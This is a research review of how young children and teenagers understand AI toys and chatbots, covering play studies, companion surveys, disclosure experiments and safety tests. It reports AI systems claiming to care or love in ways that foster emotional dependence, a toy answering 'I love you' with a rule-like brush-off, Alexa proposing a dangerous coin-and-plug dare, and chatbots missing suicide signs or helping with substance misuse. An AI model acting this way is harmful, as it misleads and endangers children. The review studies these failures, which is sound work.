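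Gabbo was also bad at pretending. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, Gabbo said it couldn't open the present and then changed the subject. Another child told Gabbo it was time to go to sleep, and it explained that it did not sleep (Spichak, 2026, *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*). LLMs can make up stories with children, as the red panda Fluffo did, so the technology doesn't rule out pretending. But a lot of pretend play depends on gestures and objects, which a toy that relies on speech will miss.

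Gabbo's answers were true, but a toy can join in pretend play without deceiving a child. A child who hands over an imaginary present knows that the box isn't there, so the toy could thank her and guess what was inside. Telling a small child "I love you too" is riskier, because she may well believe it.

Gabbo also responded poorly when children expressed feelings. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." When a five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". Better speech recognition might have prevented the first reply. The second sounds like a safety rule written for adults. Goodacre and Gibson want toys to do less to encourage children to befriend or confide in them, so they would presumably welcome some reserve. But a five-year-old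 can't learn from that reply that the toy is unable to love her.

Goodacre worries that children may share their feelings with a toy instead of an adult and get no comfort from either. This could happen, but parents took part in these play sessions, so the study can't show what a sad child does when alone with Gabbo.

The benefits in the report are mostly ones that parents and educators hope for. Most of them thought that AI toys could help children develop communication skills, and some parents were keen to buy one. The account of the play sessions doesn't include a measure of whether the children's language improved. Spichak mentions a more specific possible benefit, citing Suskind, who says that children who are anxious about reading aloud find it easier with a social robot but still need to learn to read in front of people.

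The researchers kept the study small so that they could watch each child closely. A study of 14 children and one toy can show that a problem occurs, but not how often. The study also did not compare Gabbo with an ordinary soft toy. Children hug and kiss teddy bears too, and Goodacre accepts that the affection children showed Gabbo might simply reflect vivid imaginations. Giving some children the same toy with its voice switched off would show how much of the affection depends on the toy talking.

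*A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* narrowed 346 search results to seven studies of toys for children aged five and under. It found little or no evidence about how the toys affect development or mental health. Spichak reports that all seven studies appeared between 2019 and 2022, before LLMs became common, and that only one of the toys, a reading robot called Luka, is on sale. Spichak also cites an estimate that companies sold 22 million AI toys in 2025.

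### From curiosity to hostility

Somewhat older children soon lost patience with the same company's toys. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, studied eight children aged six to 11 in October 2025. The children belonged to a group that helps researchers at the University of Washington to design technology. In two sessions, they played in small groups with Gabbo and two other Curio toys, Grem and Grok. (This Grok is a plush rocket, not the chatbot of the same name.)

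The children began by asking the toys their names, birthdays and favourite foods, and squealed when one toy said its favourite number was seven. A girl the researchers call Ivy hugged it. She was disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted the toys to be able to talk to the children whenever they liked.

Then the conversations started to break down. The toys talked over the children, forgot what the children had just asked for and started again with "What would you like to do today?" When children wanted music, the toys sent them to the company's app, which two boys called "advertising". A teddy bear is quiet as soon as the child stops speaking for it, but these toys were supposed to stop when told "go to sleep", and "go to bed" didn't work. A boy who had tried several versions complained that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

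The children repeated themselves, raised their voices, shook the toys and banged on the toys' heads rather than giving up at once. By contrast, the American children who talked with an AI storyteller let most misunderstandings pass. The Washington children wanted something specific, such as a different song or silence, so the difference supports the view that children correct a machine when they think it is worth the effort.

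Some of the children then insulted the toys, calling them "ugly", "dumb" and "evil", and joked about throwing them into the ocean. One boy, Joon, said he wanted to "kill" Grok, which misheard this as "killing rocks" and kept chatting. The toys stayed friendly throughout and often apologised. Dangol and colleagues think the children went further because nothing they said had any consequences.

That is plausible, but the children also had an audience of friends and good reason to be annoyed. Dangol and colleagues point out that children also test limits by breaking ordinary toys and hitting robots. If the constant friendliness was to blame, children should be less hostile towards a toy that answers an insult by ending the game. It is also unclear how the children saw the toys they were hostile to. Joon drew Grok in the water and called this a "timeout" because it hadn't listened. Adults use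 timeouts to punish children rather than to deal with faulty gadgets, but Joon may have been joking.

The researchers also gave the children unfinished comics and asked what would happen next. In one, an AI toy tells a child's secret to the family. One boy drew himself getting angry and throwing the toy in the bin. Ivy thought the toy should apologise, and imagined leaving it alone in the playroom and telling it no more secrets. She might treat a disloyal friend this way, but it is also a sensible way to treat a device that leaks information. In another comic, the toy has forgotten the child's friends, and a better memory costs $4.99 a month. A girl called Sofia asked the toy whether she really had to pay so much, as if the toy had set the price.

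In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), Dangol warns parents that AI toys could manipulate children into attachment. The study found more evidence of irritation than of attachment, though two sessions left little time for a bond to form. The toys' failures in conversation may have protected the children, since it is hard to grow fond of a toy that doesn't respond to what you say. If so, the same children could form stronger bonds with toys that converse better. The participants were also used to criticising technology, and adults were present throughout, so other children might be more forgiving at home.

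Another of the researchers, Jason Yip, is concerned about imagination. He says children have always supplied a toy's voice and movements, whereas an AI toy comes with an "imitation of imagination". Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) similarly describes a good toy as 90% kid and 10% toy. The toys in Washington often fell short of this by steering children back to set activities. But an AI toy could leave more of the inventing to the child, for instance by asking what the pirates do next and then waiting for an answer.

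### Children who design their own AI toys

In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) let 76 children aged seven to nine decide what an AI toy should be like. At a two-week summer workshop in five American schools, each child chose a familiar toy, such as a plush bear, a toy car or a tennis ball. On a website called ToyTalk, the children uploaded a photograph of the toy, described its job, personality and rules, and then talked or typed to an LLM that played the toy.

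Of the 71 children whose descriptions the researchers could analyse, 41% gave the toy a job helping or caring for people, such as cleaning or explaining homework. Another 23% wanted it to provide company or emotional support, and the same share wanted a partner for play or adventure. About two-thirds made it warm or cheerful, and 58% told it not to be rude or mean. However, the worksheet asked about the toy's "special job" and gave lists of words to choose from, so the children may have described more helpers and kind characters than they would have invented by themselves.

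Sixty-eight children went on to send their toys 2,539 messages, and Xiao and colleagues classed 1,541 of these as tests of what the toy was like or could do:

| What the child tested | Share of tests | Children who tested it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and personality | 33.2% | 61 of 68 | "What is your special job?" |
| Knowledge | 32.2% | 60 of 68 | "What is the largest dinosaur?" |
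| Abilities and limits | 21.5% | 60 of 68 | "Can you eat?" |
| Memory | 9.1% | 36 of 68 | "What's my name?" |
| Affection and friendship | 4.0% | 24 of 68 | "Do you like me?" |

Few messages were about friendship, but about a third of the children asked about it at least once. The share might be higher at home, since these children were in a classroom and their teacher had given them a storybook to ask about.

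The children also cared whether the toy stayed the same character. The researchers found 58 episodes in which a toy didn't behave as its owner expected, and in 36 of them it had forgotten something or contradicted its own identity. In 34 of those 36, the child tried to correct it, for example by telling the toy "Your name is Will" and later asking for its name again. Children mostly tried to solve the problem by talking to the toy, and went back to change its settings only three times across all 58 episodes.

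ToyTalk ran on a small LLM that received only the 12 most recent messages and a summary of the earlier ones, so a better system would probably forget less. But the children's reaction matters for any AI toy, because a company can change the toy's personality with a software update, while a teddy bear keeps its personality for as long as its owner wants. A child who corrects her toy's name may be upset if an update changes its personality.

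These children seem to have been more constructive than the ones in Washington, perhaps because they had shaped the characters themselves. Xiao and colleagues argue that this made them expect the toy to keep to what they had decided. But the children were also taking lessons about testing AI, and they could type instead of struggling to make a plush toy hear them. Comparing children who design a character with children who receive the same character ready-made would show whether designing it matters.

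### Whether personal questions fade

Two sessions or two weeks of lessons can't show how a friendship develops. In studies by Kanda's team (two months with a robot) and by Oh, Zhang and Xu (two weeks with an LLM chatbot), personal questions became less common over time. The Washington children's first-day questions to Gabbo and Grok might therefore have stopped within weeks.

The number of personal questions children ask a machine is a reasonable measure of curiosity but a poor measure of attachment. Children may ask fewer because they already know the answers, just as people stop asking a new friend how old she is once they know. Kanda's robot even told personal things about itself to children who had spent a lot of time with it, so those children had less need to ask. Some of the children may nevertheless have stopped seeing the machine as a friend. Xiao and colleagues note that the children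 with the chatbot adjusted their follow-up questions according to how accurate its answers seemed, which is how people treat a reference book.

The psychiatrist John Bowlby considered a child attached to someone if she goes to that person when frightened or hurt, is distressed when they are separated, and explores more confidently when they are near. The number of personal questions a child asks a toy doesn't show whether she is attached to it. She could stop asking them and still refuse to sleep without the toy, or ask many and soon forget it. To detect attachment, researchers would need to observe whom she turns to when she is upset and what she does when the toy is away for repair.

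Common Sense Media says its tests found that AI toys create emotional attachment through deliberate design features. Inspecting a toy can reveal features that seem intended to do this, such as lines about missing the child. Researchers have to follow children over time to find out whether these features actually create attachment, as *A super-duper awesome pet* also recommends.

In 2008, Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed young children a machine that could supposedly copy objects. Children who slept with a treasured toy mostly wanted the original back, not the copy. Researchers could use a similar choice to test whether a child is attached to an AI toy's body or its character, by offering her either her old plush toy with its memory wiped or a new one that remembers her. If she chose the old one, she would be treating it much like a teddy bear, whereas if she chose the new one, the conversations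 would seem to matter more to her than the object. An older child might feel the same about a chatbot that has no body.

### Companions and loneliness among older children

Many adolescents use AI for company. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Nearly half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, the most common rating was middling.

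A survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, produced a similar figure. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that more than a third of the adolescents and young adults had an AI companion, and that most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. The second finding is less alarming because the comparison is with only some friends or relatives, and plenty of teenagers would also rather confide in a diary than in some of their relatives.

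The Gallup figures suggest that most young people who use AI as a companion also have a strong friendship in person. About 93% of respondents had at least one. Even if everyone in the remaining 7% used AI as a companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have such a friendship. The figures don't show whether companion use affects these friendships, since a teenager could keep her best friend but see her less.

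People who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say plainly that they can't tell why, and at least four explanations would produce the same result:

- Lonely people may turn to AI. A boy who has just changed schools and knows nobody has a good reason to talk to a chatbot in the evening.
- AI may make people lonelier. A girl who talks to a chatbot every evening may stop answering her friends' messages.
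- Something else may cause both. A teenager with social anxiety may find it hard to make friends and also find a chatbot less frightening than a classmate.
- Lonely people may describe the same behaviour differently. Two girls who ask a chatbot about an argument with their mothers may do exactly the same thing, but the lonelier one may be more likely to call it companionship.

A survey that questions each person once can't show whether loneliness or companion use began first. A link between the two also doesn't show that companions fail to help. People who take painkillers are in more pain, on average, than people who don't, even though the pills relieve pain. Similarly, lonely teenagers could feel somewhat better because of a companion and still be lonelier than classmates who never wanted one.

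Questioning the same teenagers several times would help show whether loneliness leads to the use of AI companions. If those who were lonely in January were more likely than others to have started using a companion by June, loneliness would at least have come first. But something else could have caused both, such as a family break-up that made a boy lonely in January and left him with more time alone in the spring. To address this, researchers could ask a random half of existing users to stop for a month, then compare how lonely the two halves felt. The effect may also differ between people. A chatbot could help a shy boy rehearse what he wants to say to a classmate, but give another boy a reason not to speak to anyone.

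The survey's other results suggest that offline relationships matter a good deal. Young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, but the quality of online-only friendships had no comparable link to loneliness. Young people who had none of the kinds of friendship Gallup asked about were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers adjusted for country, age, gender and relationship with parents. These are also correlations from a single survey, so they don't show that finding such an adult would make a lonely teenager less lonely or less interested in an AI companion.

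Gallup's youngest respondents were 15. They had learned what friendship is before chatbots could imitate it, and most could compare an AI companion with friends they had known for years. The three-year-olds who hugged Gabbo have had much less time to learn the difference between a friend and an imitation, so how teenagers use companions today may poorly predict how those children will use them at 15.

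## What changes children's understanding

A child's idea of a talking toy depends partly on the toy itself, such as whether it has a friendly voice or says it missed her. It also depends on what people tell her about it, what she learns at school and which other machines she has used. Most research on these influences is still about robots and scripted assistants, but a few studies from 2025 and 2026 used LLMs.

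### What makes an LLM chatbot seem human

Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies in which people under 18 used a chatbot built on an LLM. They collected the features that seemed to lead children to anthropomorphise the chatbots and sorted them into four "drivers":

| Driver | Studies | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
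| Human-like persona | 19 | Has a backstory, a voice or facial expressions, or calls itself "I" |
| Supportive companionship | 16 | Presents itself as a friend, encourages the child, jokes |
| Adaptive scaffolding | 14 | Adjusts its questions and hints to the child |
| Non-human body | 10 | Appears as an animal, a tree or even a lagoon, often with matching speech and movement |

The review links personas, companionship and adaptive help to Epley's three causes of anthropomorphism. Its link between adaptive help and the wish to understand the machine is doubtful. In Epley's theory, people have more reason to anthropomorphise something that is hard to predict, so a chatbot that becomes easier to understand should give them less reason to do so.

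Jayathilake and Ma also argue that conversation alone can make a chatbot seem human, since children treated even a tree as a social partner. If so, making a chatbot look like a machine would do little to stop children anthropomorphising it. But some of these characters also had voices or cartoon faces, and the review doesn't compare them with silent versions, so conversation may not have been the only cause.

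A review like this can show that similar reactions occur with different chatbots and in different countries, which makes them unlikely to be specific to one product, but it can't establish how common the reactions are or what causes them. The table counts the studies that reported each feature and doesn't measure how strongly the feature affected children. Only three of the 35 studies were purely quantitative, most lasted one or a few sessions, and 28 used OpenAI's models.

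The review's conclusions about age are weaker still. It reports that romantic attachment to chatbots and deliberate abuse of them appear only in adolescence, but both findings come from a single study. Few of the 35 studies included children under six, so researchers may not have looked for reactions that seem to be missing at that age.

### Voice, face, small talk and memory

Researchers have rarely varied a machine's voice or name while keeping everything else the same. Bharadwaj and Dubé cite Strathmann's team, who think a natural-sounding voice is a strong cue to anthropomorphise, and a 2020 study in which teenagers gave a robot a gender although the researchers had not given it one. A name may have a similar effect, but products usually combine it with a voice and a personality, so it is hard to tell how much the name contributes.

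There is more evidence about faces and movement. Besides the Korean films and the pictures of NAO and Robovie, there is a 2021 study, described by Bharadwaj and Dubé, in which children judged a robot to be more alive if it moved more autonomously and spoke more idiosyncratically. Since that robot differed from the others in both movement and speech, we can't say which mattered more.

The best evidence is for the effect of responsiveness. Korean five-year-olds called a robot alive more often when it gave sensible replies. When a machine stops responding sensibly, the failure may remind some children that they are talking to a machine, but others explain it in human terms. Twelve of the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed report such explanations, for example that a silent chatbot was tired, scared or not listening.

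In *The wizard and I* (2022), Caroline van Straten and colleagues had 168 children aged seven to ten meet a NAO robot, which described itself to some of them and not to others. The self-description had no detectable effect on how close the children felt to the robot or how much they trusted it, but it made them see the robot as less like themselves. Perhaps hearing a robot describe itself makes the differences more obvious. Each child met the robot only once, though, and self-description might have more effect over several weeks.

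Memory is harder to study in one session because there is little to remember. Jayathilake and Ma report that children tested whether chatbots remembered earlier details, and that some became frustrated when a chatbot they saw as a friend forgot their shared history. Similarly, American children corrected their AI toys for forgetting their own names. Neither result shows that a better memory makes a chatbot seem more like a person.

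### A chatbot that says it cares

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, December 2025) reports an experiment on what happens when a chatbot claims to have feelings. In the experiment, 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 read two conversations, written by GPT-4.5, between a chatbot and a student whose ideas had been ignored by their group. In the "relational" conversation, the chatbot said that it cared, was proud of the student and would always be there to listen. In the "transparent" one, it said that AI doesn't experience feelings and explained what often helps in such situations.

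The adolescents rated the relational chatbot higher on five-point scales, by 0.79 points for emotional closeness, 0.73 for human-likeness and 0.31 for trust. Among those who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. Parents who read the same conversations were more cautious, but 53% preferred the relational chatbot for their child.

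The adolescents may well have found the transparent chatbot less helpful than the other one. They rated its helpfulness 0.41 points lower, a larger difference than the one in trust. Because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found both chatbots similarly helpful.

The experiment also can't show the effect of disclosure alone. The transparent chatbot disclosed its lack of feelings in half a sentence, and the two conversations also differed in warmth, praise and the amount of general advice. Adding a chatbot that is both honest and warm would help separate the effects of honesty and coldness. It could say, for instance, "I can't feel hurt, but that sounds hard, and we can work out what to tell them." The adolescents were also reading about somebody else's problem, and might have reacted differently if they had been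 upset themselves.

### Telling children what a robot lacks

Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, studied disclosure with 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine. Each child spent about 12 minutes with a NAO robot, which asked about their favourite colour, played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. She told half of the children what the robot lacked, for example that "robots don't have favorite things" and that Nao doesn't care if it loses. She told the others unrelated facts, such as that there are many kinds of colours. These are the average ratings from 1 to 5:

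| Rating | Told what the robot lacked | Told unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| The robot is human-like | 2.22 | 3.53 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| Closeness to the robot | 3.75 | 3.89 |

Every difference was statistically reliable except the one for closeness. The children may partly have been repeating what an adult had just told them 14 times, especially when they said the robot wasn't alive. This is less likely to explain the fall in trust, because the experimenter never said the robot was untrustworthy. The trust questions were about whether Nao was honest and could keep a secret, so the result doesn't show whether the children would have been less likely to believe its factual claims. Van Straten and colleagues also suggest that some children may have thought the robot was hiding its limitations.

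Earlier studies found that explaining how a robot works or letting children control it hardly changed how children saw the robot. Van Straten and colleagues think this is because those studies explained the machinery instead of telling children that the robot had no thoughts or feelings. If a child already believes that people built the robot and that it can be happy, seeing its wires gives her no reason to stop believing it can be happy.

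*The wizard and I* partly supports this explanation. Children who could see that a person was controlling the robot thought it was less autonomous and less human-like than other children did, but there was no detectable effect on whether they thought it was alive, how much they trusted it or how close they felt to it.

In *Transparent robots* (2023), van Straten's team had the robot tell children that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. Among 276 children aged eight to ten, this reduced both trust and closeness. The fall in closeness may mean the message has more effect when it comes from the robot. But this study was almost twice as large as the 2020 study, which could easily have missed a small effect. Researchers could settle this by having a robot give the message to one group and an adult give it to another.

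None of this can be copied unchanged to an LLM toy. The experimenter in 2020 said that robots can only say what is in their computer and that Nao couldn't react to whatever came into a child's mind. This was true of Nao, but a child would soon notice that it isn't true of an LLM. An honest explanation would say that the toy can respond to almost anything a child tells it but doesn't care about her as a friend does. That is harder for a young child to understand.

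Reminders might also do harm. In a commentary on LLMs for children, Gökçe Şahin suggests age-appropriate disclaimers, but also cites a 2026 paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warn that reminders can be risky. Some laws already require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, so it matters how a lonely child reacts to hearing it mid-conversation. We can't learn this from the robot experiments, because they took place during cheerful play sessions.

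### Teaching children how AI works

Lessons can explain more than a disclaimer, but they don't always make machines seem less human. In 2019 Randi Williams, Hae Won Park and Cynthia Breazeal tested PopBots, a kit that children aged four to six use to train a small robot. The children taught it the rules of rock-paper-scissors, for example, and gave it examples of healthy and unhealthy food so it could sort other foods. Children who did better on tests of the material tended to see robots as people who were smarter than them, while those who did worse tended to see robots as toys that were less smart than them.

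This counts against the idea that children stop seeing a machine as a person once they understand how it learns. It doesn't show that understanding AI made the children anthropomorphise robots, because the more advanced children may have differed in other ways, and "person" may have seemed a better answer than "toy" for something that learns.

Older children and teenagers also felt closer to Alexa after learning to program it. In *Alexa, Can I Program You?*, Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng (2021) taught 47 American students aged 11 to 18 to build new functions for Alexa during a five-day online course. On a seven-point scale, the students' average rating of Alexa's intelligence rose from 5.6 to 6.0, and their rating of how close they felt to it rose from 3.0 to 3.5. There was no reliable change in how alive, human-like or trustworthy they thought it was.

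A second course, for children averaging 14 years old and their parents, had a similar effect. Participants came to see conversational agents as slightly more like a friend and less like a co-worker (Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues, 2022, *Learning Affects Trust*). About a quarter said that programming an agent had changed how much they trusted agents, most often because they had learned where agents get their information.

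People may grow fond of something they have made, but neither course had a comparison group that spent the same time just using Alexa, so familiarity alone might have made the students feel closer to it. The courses at least show that learning about a system's sources can make people reconsider its answers while they come to like the system more.

The most recent teaching study, *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), had 115 learners aged about eight to 18 design and test LLM chatbots. (The 76 youngest seem to be the children who designed AI toys for Xiao and colleagues.) If a student's instructions were vague, the software secretly added plausible mistakes to the chatbot's answers so that students would encounter them. After the course, the middle- and high-school students rated their knowledge of AI and its errors more highly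 than before. However, these were self-ratings, and no comparison group answered the same questions without taking the course.

Some of the students had an unusual idea of trustworthiness. The students aged 10 to 13 made 34 chatbots for hobbies and designed ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student, who had made such a chatbot and a more serious one, called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. A child who tells a researcher she trusts a chatbot may therefore mean that it works as intended, not that she believes what it says.

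The younger students also tended to make their chatbots sound more confident, while those aged 14 to 18 made theirs more open about their limits. The groups took different courses and the older one made only 17 chatbots, so age may not explain the difference. Still, if younger children think a trustworthy chatbot should sound certain, teaching them that a confident answer can be wrong may help more than explaining how an LLM works.

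### Whether knowledge changes feelings or behaviour

Eight of the studies in Jayathilake and Ma's review describe "dual consciousness," in which a child knows a chatbot is a program but responds to it as a social partner. For example, a child might say people programmed the chatbot and then ask whether it feels happy. Jayathilake and Ma consider this a willing suspension of disbelief. That seems plausible, though curiosity could prompt the same question.

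In MIT Media Lab's *Making new robot friends*, a researcher had just told a group of children that a person was controlling their robot when one boy asked to teach the robot to make a paper aeroplane. The researcher asked whether he wanted to teach a person instead, but he said he wanted to teach the robot. He might have forgotten the explanation, or he might have understood it and still preferred the character, much as children talk to a puppet when they can see the puppeteer.

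Knowing that a machine has no feelings seems to change what children say about it more than how much they like it. There is less evidence about behaviour. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Jacqueline Kory Westlund and colleagues introduced a robot to some children as a social partner and to others as a machine. They expected the social introduction to make children look at the robot more, laugh more and behave more politely. Van Straten and colleagues report that the introduction made no difference to speech, smiling or courtesy. It did affect where children looked, but Bharadwaj and Dubé report that children looked longer at the robot when it was introduced as a machine.

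Warnings about particular answers may affect behaviour more than a general statement such as "I am an AI". Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which learners accepted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. A child can apply this kind of warning directly to the answer in front of her, without having to work out what being an AI implies about it.

Children can use a toy sensibly and still like it. A girl can love her AI bear but keep secrets from it and check with her father whether what it says is true. Studies of disclosure and teaching should measure such behaviour directly, preferably some weeks later, rather than rely on whether children feel less close to the machine.

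### Adults, experience and culture

Parents probably influence children's ideas about AI even when they don't teach them about it. Bharadwaj and Dubé cite research in which children's judgements of a machine's intelligence resembled their parents'. Parents may have passed on their views, but families also share devices and experiences, which could explain the resemblance. Having other people nearby can matter too. In another study cited by Bharadwaj and Dubé, children anthropomorphised a teaching robot more when they worked with it alone than in teams. Kim and colleagues' study of the red panda Fluffo found that a parent's presence changed the link between children's beliefs and their brain activity.

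Age is the best-documented influence up to about seven, but it may matter less later. Kim, Xie and Yang found no link between age and how human-like 11- to 15-year-olds thought the chatbots were, though older adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly less. Age is also hard to separate from experience, because older children have had more lessons and used more devices.

The evidence on experience is inconsistent. Children in Strathmann's study anthropomorphised a voice assistant less as they used it, but Dietz and colleagues found only a weak hint that having several smart speakers at home made a difference. Before the course in *Learning Affects Trust*, people who had already learned about AI thought Alexa was more human-like than others did. Age may explain this. *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022), which also reports on parents and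 children who learned to program Alexa, found that the children thought it was more human-like than the parents did.

The effect of culture is harder to isolate, because countries differ in other ways too. In 2014 Suleman Shahid, Emiel Krahmer and Marc Swerts compared children aged 8 and 12 in Pakistan and the Netherlands who played a guessing game alone, with a friend or with iCat, a robot with an expressive cat's face. The children enjoyed playing with the robot more than playing alone but less than playing with a friend. Pakistani children enjoyed playing with the robot more than Dutch children did, and younger children enjoyed it more than older ones.

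These differences are in enjoyment, so they don't show whether Pakistani children thought the robot had more of a mind. These children may have had less experience with robots and found iCat more exciting, or felt freer to show that they were having fun. In *Learning Affects Trust*, after programming Alexa, participants from the United States, Singapore, Canada and New Zealand thought it was less competent than did participants from a second group of countries, mainly Indonesia. Each group had only about 20 people, including both parents and children.

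Language may explain some differences that seem cultural. *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* also reports that people who used agents in their first language thought Alexa was more human-like than did people who used them in another language. An assistant may seem more like a person to someone who can speak to it easily and whose accent it recognises. To separate language from culture, researchers could give bilingual children the same chatbot in each of their languages. They could then compare these children's answers with those of children in other countries who speak one of the same languages.

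## How children's understanding bears on harm and benefit

A four-year-old may believe her talking bear has feelings without being harmed by the belief. It harms her only if it changes what she does, the bear responds badly, and she ends up worse off than she would have been otherwise. Most studies cover only one of these steps, so inferring risk from them takes some care.

### From a belief to an outcome

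Suppose the girl believes that the bear can keep a secret. The argument that this puts her at risk runs from a belief to an action, a reply and an outcome:

1. She believes that nobody else will learn what she tells the bear.
2. She tells it something she has kept from her parents.
3. The bear sends the recording to its manufacturer, which stores it.
4. Somebody who shouldn't have the recording gets hold of it, and she suffers as a result.

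Suppose that half of all children hold this belief, half of those tell the toy a real secret, the company mishandles half of those secrets, and one in ten mishandled secrets does harm. About one child in 80 would then be harmed. These figures are invented, but they show that a survey could find that half of children hold a risky belief even though almost 99% come to no harm from it. One in 80 would still be a lot of children if millions owned the toy. The calculation leaves out children who know that the bear is online and tell it their secrets anyway.

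### Five risks

| Risk | Belief | Action | Reply | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Children who think a robot knows a lot trust it more | They follow an accurate robot, and most stop after two mistakes | LLMs make some errors in fluent, confident language | Whether children remember the errors or act on them |
| Disclosure of secrets | Researchers have rarely asked children who else might learn a secret | Children told a robot a pretend secret as readily as they told an adult | Some companies store chats and train models on them | What happens to real secrets and to the children who told them |
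| Harmful suggestions | Thinking a doll truthful did not predict going along with it | Robots swayed children's answers about lines, but a doll rarely got them to open a forbidden box | Products have occasionally suggested something dangerous | How often children at home do what a machine suggests |
| Emotional dependence | Young children often say that machines have feelings | Some hug AI toys and say they love them | Some products claim to care and invite more conversation | Whether the bond leaves children worse off |
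| Lost time with people | It is unclear which beliefs matter | Some teenagers take serious problems to AI instead of a person | Chatbots are available at any hour | Whether children spend less time with people |

The evidence on false information is the most complete, but it does not show whether errors leave children with lasting false beliefs. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote 500 questions that children aged seven to 11 might ask and put them to 13 LLMs, most of them small. Another LLM, used to check the answers, found factual errors in 3.4% of them. When the wording made it clear that a child was asking, the share rose to 7.6%, perhaps because the models simplified too much.

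Reported incidents can show that a product gave a bad reply, but not how often this happens. In 2021, Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old girl touch a live plug with a coin. OECD's *AI Chatbots' Empathy Gap Poses Risks to Children* (2024) classes this as an AI incident, a label that covers both harm and near-harm. This was near-harm because the girl's mother stepped in, as Futurism's *No, Alexa, no!* recounts, and the girl did not act on the suggestion.

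Lost time is hard to measure because it depends on what the child would have done instead. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* cites a 2025 survey in which 33% of teenagers who used AI companions had at least once chosen one over a person for an important or serious conversation. That figure would include both a boy who asked a chatbot about a panic attack at two in the morning and told his sister at breakfast, and one who no longer talks to his sister.

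*The Trojan Teddy Bear* (Rosalsky, 2026) reports an expert's concern that AI toys could crowd out the relationships younger children need most. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe what might be lost as "serve and return", the term Harvard's Center on the Developing Child uses for the back-and-forth between a child and a caregiver that helps shape the growing brain. A child loses some of this if half an hour with a toy replaces a chat with her father, but not if it replaces a cartoon. To find out what the toy replaces, researchers would need to record how she spends the whole day, with and without it.

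### Kurian's empathy gap

Nomisha Kurian, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that chatbots have an "empathy gap". According to the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'*, she thinks children are likely to treat a chatbot as a nearly human confidant, while the system may miss what they need. In *AI's empathy gap*, the abstract of a talk, she traces the danger to both anthropomorphism and flaws in how software processes language. In her argument, a chatbot's caring tone encourages a child to confide in it, but its reply then fails to meet the child's needs.

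Kurian based this on reported cases and on research into child development. Some of the cases involved adult researchers posing as children, according to The Sector's *New study proposes child safe framework for AI*, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are. The Alexa incident, in which the speaker passed on a dangerous dare, is also a weak example of an empathy gap because it involved no pretense of caring.

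Part of the argument is that LLMs rely on statistics and do not understand language as people do. Even if this is true, it doesn't determine how well they respond. A system with no feelings could reliably tell a frightened child to find her mother. Caring about a child doesn't guarantee a good response either, since even a loving grandparent can miss a hint. Whether the gap harms children depends on what chatbots say to them, which researchers can test.

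### How LLMs answer children in distress

The largest test so far is by Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, covering subjects such as abuse, medication and reliance on AI. An LLM played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and another LLM judged the replies against 22 safety criteria. In about half of the conversations, the chatbot had extra instructions saying that the user was a teenager and telling it to put safety first and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. These are some of the failure rates:

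| Criterion | No extra instructions | Teen instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Avoiding emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Keeping romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Not helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The failure rates are higher than they would be in typical conversations, because each scenario had several versions, in which the teenager might accept help, refuse it or keep pushing, and a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any of them. But replies that didn't fail weren't necessarily good. With the teen instructions, 67% of the replies on emotional dependence only partly met the criterion, and fewer than one in five fully met it.

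The results support part of Kurian's argument. Instructions readily stopped chatbots from saying things they shouldn't, but did not help them detect a worrying hint. A year earlier, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) had similarly found that leading chatbots gave appropriate answers to clear statements in short exchanges but missed clues in longer conversations.

Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that nine of the chatbots wrote before replying. When the reasoning missed a risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it identified the risk but didn't include a plan to do everything the criterion required, 58% failed, compared with 14% when the plan was complete. So a chatbot can recognise that a teenager is in trouble and still not ask the obvious question, often because the teenager has already refused help. However, the reasoning text may not reflect everything that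 shaped the reply, and the cases in which chatbots noticed the risk may have been easier.

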